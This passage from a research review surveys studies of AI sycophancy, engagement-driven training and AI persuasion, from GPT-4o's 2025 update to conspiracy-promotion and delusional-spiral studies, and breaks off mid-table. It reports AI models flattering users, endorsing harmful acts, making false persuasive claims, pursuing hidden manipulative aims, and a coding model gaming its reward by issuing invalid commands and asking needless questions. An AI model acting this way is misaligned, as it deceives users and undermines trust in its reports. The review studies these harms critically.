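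OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback. Longer-term feedback might not have prevented it. New York Times reporting, quoted in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, describes several candidate versions. According to four employees, people in user tests preferred the replies of one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

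A company that tries several versions of an AI system and keeps the one people return to most will favour whatever brings them back, even if return visits are not part of any reward. This selection is a kind of training, much like the copying of successful programs in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

The update supports part of what Williams and colleagues predicted. Users' approval probably helped push a large commercial model towards validating harmful impulses, and OpenAI's tests missed it. But OpenAI does not report that the model singled out exploitable users. It flattered people so widely and crudely that they complained within days. A model that flattered only 2% of users this way would have drawn far fewer complaints.

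OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later measurements suggest that the effect is broad. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that called for correction or at least some pushback. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

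### How much of sycophancy comes from approval

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like agreement, so training on their ratings teaches models to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this holds. In an idealised version of the training, each possible reply ends up with

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β · r)

where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard training pushes. Suppose a user states something false, the model agrees 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, the model will agree 54% of the time, with β = 2 it will agree 76% of the time, and with β = 3, 90%. If corrections scored one point more instead, β = 1 would cut agreement to 14%. The same method can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies score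 higher. A model that never agreed with the false statement in the first place has nothing to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. For about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

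They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because people will tend to prefer replies that repeat their own mistakes. If they are right, thumbs buttons are a riskier source of reward than paid raters, who may not share the user's mistake. They did not test this, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a pattern that fits when they compared preferred and rejected replies in three public collections of human ratings. Overall, the preferred reply was only slightly more validating, and often in cases where the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies to their own questions, the more validating reply won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points, when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, which gathered ratings from people in five countries, it lost slightly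 more often than it won. The collections differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenge the usual explanation more directly. They measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests, for a total of nine comparisons. Models that had learned to imitate examples of good replies already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of how readily models validate people who ask for personal advice, most of the increase came from training on the example replies.

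This is good evidence that approval is not the main source of sycophancy in those three models. It is weaker evidence about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the models learned from fixed collections of preferences rather than from continued retraining on live users' reactions. Sycophancy learned from examples also gives approval training something to amplify, which the formula of Shapira and colleagues requires.

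Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, a modest effect given that the researchers had looked for the values most likely to cause it.

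### Training on real users

Companies still train AI models on their users' behaviour. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept slightly more of its edits and complained slightly less. They also found two ways the model had gamed its reward. Composer's training originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user unnecessary questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The booking assistant similarly learned to avoid the step that brought bad ratings.

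Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done. The argument is convincing for code, where a programmer soon finds out whether the program runs, but much less so for personal advice. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband may never learn what better advice would have led to.

Meta's chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are closer to that case. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model that Meta optimised for engagement. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were.

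The team also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and concluded that neither was suitable to use directly as a reward. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and thanks are common, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to favour flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users usually didn't press the button until they had a final answer.

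Training pushed version 12 too hard. The reward model scored it higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of messages from real users, well above the usual 50–65%, but usage fell by 2.9% and version 12 began to overuse emoji. Meta then capped the share of messages on which the reward model could prefer a new version at 65%.

That ceiling guards against a reward model that no longer predicts engagement, but it offers no protection if people engage more with replies that are bad for them. Meta also kept the two predictors in a lesser role, to help choose which replies the next version should imitate, so users' approval still shapes the model. Nie and colleagues describe separate safety checks and track refusals, preachy tone and repeated phrases, but their main quality measures don't include sycophancy or manipulation. Their results therefore can't show whether people chatted more because the chatbot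 was better company or because it told them what they wanted to hear.

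## Persuasion by argument in conversation

Training on users' approval mostly rewards a model for agreeing with people, but a model can also argue with them. Whoever writes the system prompt can tell it to promote a policy, a candidate or a conspiracy theory. Researchers have run large experiments to measure how much such a model changes people's views and what makes it persuasive.

### How far one conversation moves opinion

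The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model and then rated their agreement again. The experiments used 19 models, from one small enough to run on a laptop up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and 707 issues balanced between left and right. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant of a set position. Participants had to send only two messages to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges over nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

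On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 15.2 points. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the model. A conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what made the conversations more persuasive.

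| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
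| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from OpenAI's post-training, which outsiders cannot inspect. The difference is larger than the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times the computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion, rather than to predict approval. At each turn the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a large company or its safeguards.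 Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no detectable gain.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). They instructed the model to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots strengthened supporters' views but seemed to have a larger effect on people who initially opposed the candidate. Arguments based on facts also worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

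### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight prompts drawn from research on persuasion. In one they told the model to tell stories, in another to appeal to the participant's moral values, and in another to draw out the participant's views before arguing, a method known as deep canvassing. The prompt to use facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points. The prompts for moral appeals and deep canvassing had smaller effects than a prompt simply to be persuasive.

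The most persuasive prompts also produced the most checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. This is a correlation, since a prompt that asks for facts also changes other things about a conversation.

A later contest with human experts gives stronger evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more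 than the debaters did.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second round, the researchers limited some of the AI models to the debaters' reply length and speed. Those models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying their own transcripts. The restriction also gave participants more time to think of objections, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the result.

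Many of the models' factual claims were false, so their persuasion was less rational than it looked. Across the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the figure was much lower for some of the most persuasive setups. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. Using the reward model to choose replies also slightly reduced the open models' accuracy.

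The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pressed to produce many claims may run out of true ones. In the contest with the debaters, though, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly any more likely to say that their partner had lied.

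A persuader who does not care about accuracy therefore loses almost nothing by getting things wrong. Even when every claim is true, nobody can properly weigh three dozen of them in 15 minutes. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count arguments in impenetrable jargon as rational persuasion, because the listener cannot assess them. The same objection could apply to arguments that arrive too fast.

Instructions to be truthful did not fully solve the problem in the election experiments. Vargiu and Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that a model's knowledge may be better on one side of a political question than the other, so its errors can be uneven despite instructions to tell the truth.

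### Whether personalisation increases persuasion

Many people worry that an AI will learn someone's weak points and tailor its arguments to them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation in 2025. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than one point. In the simplest version, the model saw the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. The others added details such as age, education, party and trust in AI, and used them to train the persuading model or to choose its replies.

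Two earlier experiments also found little benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 received data about each reader, but its tailored political messages were not detectably more persuasive than its general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either tailored or interactive messages over a generic one. The result on interaction conflicts with the 41% and 52% gains from conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in a much larger sample.

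Other studies, by contrast, have found that personalization makes persuasion more effective. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative AI* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) found that, in debates with online participants, GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had personal information about the person it was debating.

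The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement, which is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. The studies also used different kinds of personal information. Knowing that someone is 45 and votes Labour may help a model less than knowing that they are anxious and dislike risk. The 2025 result is the best evidence on political arguments because the sample was very large and the researchers measured opinions before and after. It suggests a real but small benefit.

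That result does not rule out a larger benefit from personalisation over a long relationship. The "unpersonalised" models could still read and respond to everything the participant typed, so the experiments measured only what a profile adds to a conversation that is already partly personal. None gave a model a memory of months of conversations about someone's private life. An assistant with such a memory could also choose when to raise a subject, which a single conversation on an assigned topic cannot test.

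### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people could tell good evidence from bad, a chatbot would persuade them of true claims more easily than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. More than nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

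The table shows the average change in belief. Participants talked to GPT-4o in the first three experiments and, in the fourth, to newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
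| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as well as it refuted them, and OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. However, the truth had an advantage in producing large changes in belief. With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

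Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left refutation about as effective as before. The drop occurred partly because the model sometimes began listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory, but the model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that gave a false impression, which checking each claim separately would not catch. The assistant that lists the real advantages of leasing a car but leaves out the mileage limit misleads in the same way.

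GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case in favour. The other three usually complied, and 41% of Claude's claims, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's were false. GPT-5.2's refusals show that a company can build a capable model that resists this instruction, but the model might still follow a subtler one, such as a request to favour one side of a dispute over tax.

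Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed exactly the claims they had heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may be corrected weeks later, after repeating the claims to friends, or not at all. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not leave participants uncorrected to see how long the false beliefs would last.

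People were also more careful about what they would post publicly. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with either Claude or Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. Reluctance to post could slow the spread of a false belief, but someone who holds it may still act on it, for example by refusing a vaccine.

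The evidence is less clear on whether people can sense that a chatbot is misleading them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial. But in an analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations where the model followed its instructions, the chatbot that argued against the theory received higher ratings. Costello and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

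### Agents with hidden aims

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) tested agents that hid their aims. Its 233 participants faced financial decisions, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Some talked to an agent that tried only to help them, some to an agent with a hidden objective, and others to an agent that had both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics for reaching it.

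Both manipulative agents shifted people's choices and how they rated the options. These measures come closer than those in the political experiments to capturing what people want, although a rating can also change because someone comes to believe something false about an option. The tactics made no clear difference, so a company that gives an assistant a hidden goal may not need to teach it how to manipulate. But with only 233 people divided among three agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the tactics. It also measured preferences straight after the conversation, so it provides little evidence about lasting changes in what people want.

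### Moral judgements after two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

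The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 of the people who returned had any ratings that started low. The average rating for the acts without persuasion barely changed.

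Regression to the mean could also explain these results. Answers on a scale vary from day to day, so someone who gives an unusually high or low rating once will probably give a less extreme one next time. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, its effect would look much like this regression. The main analysis could not detect regression in the control acts, because they included both high and low ratings and so started near the middle on average. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the changes would largely cancel out.

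The study's persuasion index has the same flaw. For the acts the chatbot argued about, it counts any move towards the middle as positive, whether up or down. For the control acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose that in both conditions one rating falls from 8 to 6 and another rises from 4 to 5, so each changes by a quarter of its starting value. These same changes give an average index of 0.25 for the persuasion acts and zero for the control acts.

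Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean in their supplement by splitting the control acts into those initially rated above 5 and those initially rated below it. Right after the conversation, the ratings the chatbot argued about had changed significantly, but neither group of control ratings had. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the difference for high ratings only just reached statistical significance.

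The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, the control ratings that had started high fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the control ratings were moving closer to the persuaded ones. They do not report the comparison that matters, which is between the first rating and the last for persuasion and control acts with similar starting points. For low ratings, the change over the two weeks did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

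The claim that the effect grew stronger has little support, because the ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. The experiment also did not test firmly held values. The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had judged moderately immoral, with average confidence between about 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, the researchers also infer that they did not notice the persuasion, but people can like someone who is plainly trying to change their mind.

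A better design would randomly assign the chatbot to argue for or against a belief, as Costello and colleagues did. Their two groups started with similar beliefs and moved in opposite directions, which regression to the mean cannot explain.

### Paid participants and ordinary life

The participants in nearly all of these experiments had agreed to take part, and many were paid to read what the chatbot wrote. A political campaign has to attract its audience first. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed 8,253 people on Meta's platforms an advertisement offering a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Only 73 of them, less than 1%, sent it two or more messages.

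Chen and colleagues also ran survey experiments with over 10,000 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives the impression that chatbots were more persuasive in the election experiments, but Chen and colleagues had the advantage of testing both in the same experiment. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

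They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter and video advertising about $100. These figures assume that an advertisement in real life would have only 1% of its effect in the survey, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

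*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues more broadly for scepticism, because most people follow little political news and will probably continue to, which limits how much any new persuader can achieve. Suspicion may limit it further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT defended the consensus among economists and was less persuasive to people who saw it as politically biased. Just knowing that they were talking to an AI did not protect people in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

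It is hard to get people to talk to campaign chatbots, which is a strong argument against fears about them. The argument is much weaker for assistants that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week without being paid to. If OpenAI, or a government with power over OpenAI, wanted ChatGPT to favour one side, the audience would already be there. ChatGPT would still have to wait for users to raise the subject or raise it itself, and heavy-handed arguments might drive users away. Nobody has measured how persuasive an assistant would be under those conditions.

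Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to the debaters, canvassers and AI models five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, but 1.9 points is small. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

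Sceptics also point out that giving a survey answer is not the same as taking action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, talking to an AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. When participants could donate from a £1 bonus, AI models also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Four and a half months later, though, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

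The petition experiments make it harder to draw conclusions from the rest of the research, because the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of the eight strategies tested, giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect on signing, though it worked well for changing opinions. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A chatbot can thus get people to act without changing what they believe or want, by prompting them to do something they already favoured. Signing a petition takes a minute, so the result may not carry over to voting or leaving a job.

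Even a lasting change of opinion may reflect new beliefs rather than new preferences. The importance of factual claims suggests that much of the measured persuasion comes from changed beliefs. Researchers could test this by correcting the false claims and measuring how much of the new opinion remained. If someone still supported a new railway after learning that it would cost more than the chatbot had claimed, the conversation might have changed what she values as well as what she believes.

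## Agreement, attachment and surrendered judgement

A chatbot can influence someone's beliefs without arguing for a position. For example, a man might tell an assistant about a quarrel with his brother, be told that he has nothing to apologise for, and put off ringing him. In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the model a position to promote. Nobody did so here, but the man is now more sure of the opinion he already held. Training on approval can make such replies more common, but how they affect people is a separate question.

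### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first counted how often assistants show social sycophancy, their term for affirming the person rather than a claim. For example, when a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a model might answer that she did what was right for her. A test for agreement with stated facts would miss this, because the answer flatters the user while contradicting her.

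The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, 11,587 prompts of three kinds. Some were ordinary requests for advice. Others were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's verdict was that the poster had behaved badly. The rest described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work. Another language model classified each reply by whether it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

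In the headline result, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, though this seems to be a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models apparently averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases and people in none, but the figure for people is zero because of how the researchers picked the posts. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

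The rates for advice and harmful acts count only replies that took an explicit side. The median model seems to have done so for about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. If so, a typical model mostly avoided giving a verdict but still clearly endorsed about one harmful act in ten.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in one of four disputes. They weren't told the verdict, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a live model for eight rounds. The table shows how flattering replies changed their ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with critical ones.

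| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery. The effects on ratings were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about ones they have just read about.

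Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither a friendlier tone nor a label saying that an AI had written the reply changed how right they felt, although they trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and many participants described the flattering model as "fair" or "honest".

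The experiments measured intentions, not whether participants later apologised. In the preprint of the same name, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they steered people towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, where opinions can shift more easily. It is also unclear who was at fault in a real quarrel, and a woman whose partner belittles her may be better off if she stops apologising.

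A bigger difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral group, so the critical model may have produced part of the difference by changing people's minds. They had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Cheng, reports an experiment with 1,099 people that used a neutral model. One sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. This suggests that the harm from flattery alone is smaller than the table implies, but it does not overturn the earlier result, because blame is different from willingness to apologise.

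### How agreement can entrench a false belief

In this example with invented figures, a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her colleagues are plotting to have her sacked. She asks an assistant three times whether they are, and it answers yes each time. She treats each yes as an independent judgement from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. Such an adviser says yes four times as often when there is a plot as when there isn't, so each yes multiplies her odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, then 4:1, then 16:1.

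| Number of times the assistant has said yes | What she believes | Correct answer if it agrees automatically half the time | Correct answer if it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 46% | 20% |

If a user suspects a plot, an assistant that always agrees will confirm it whether or not it exists, so its answers give her no evidence. She reasons correctly from those answers, but she wrongly assumes that they depend on the facts, and she can't easily correct that mistake from inside the conversation.

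Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a longer version. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts out 50% confident in some claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice one she is more confident in. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When it is being impartial, it reports one of them at random. When it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, making something up if necessary.

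The simulation included 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every reply was. Nothing in the simulation is designed to mislead the user, but if she happens to voice the false opinion early, sycophantic replies give her evidence for it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

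Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user that it might be sycophantic both reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A chatbot limited to true statements could still choose which truths to mention. A warned user learned to discount a chatbot that agreed with her nearly all the time, but was less able to detect one that flattered her in a third of its replies. Oddly, a sycophantic chatbot that made only true statements was more dangerous to the warned user than one that lied, presumably because selected facts look more like honest evidence.

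The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The user who ends up deluded half the time reasons correctly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The warned user does much better, as she must if she reasons correctly about the chatbot. When such a user is 99% sure of something, she is wrong about one time in a hundred. Starting from even odds, she can therefore become that sure of the falsehood in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Unlike most real users, the simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult.

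Real people reason less well than this, and suspicion doesn't always protect them. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept believing them.

### Documented delusions and how common they are

Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and he cut ties with his family. According to press reports cited by Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had recorded almost 300 such cases by late 2025, and serious cases were linked to at least 14 deaths.

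*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. These people or their families had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. About half of the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed at length whether the AI was sentient. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

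The researchers had a language model label every message. By its labels, the chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to return it within the next three messages. Conversations also ran more than twice as long after a romantic message as after others. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send romantic messages.

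The chatbots responded inconsistently to signs of danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in a little over half of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Users wrote about violence towards others in 82 messages. The paper says in one place that the chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of these cases, and in another that they did so in a third. It also gives two figures for sycophancy, over 70% and over 80% of chatbot messages. Both include replies that merely restate what the user said, which good listeners also do.

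These logs show that chatbots have reinforced delusions at length. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and dropped logs without signs of delusion. They also can't show that the chatbots started the delusions. Psychiatrists were describing patients with delusions about an "influencing machine" in 1919, though a chatbot differs in that it replies to the user.

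Clinical evidence is thin. A review of a large set of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and others, cited by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Neither the 38 patients nor the 300 recorded cases can be used to calculate a rate of harm, because most people in trouble never reach a support group or a researcher, and some of those who do would have become ill even without a chatbot.

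### Letting Claude decide

A random sample of ordinary use is better evidence of frequency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could have done this analysis. Language models classified the conversations so the researchers didn't have to read them.

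The researchers looked for three ways a conversation can leave people with less control over their lives. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, they mostly measured the potential for each distortion. A doctor has similar potential to distort a patient's choices because she controls the treatment and most of the information about it, but whether she does so depends on how she behaves. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

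| Distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
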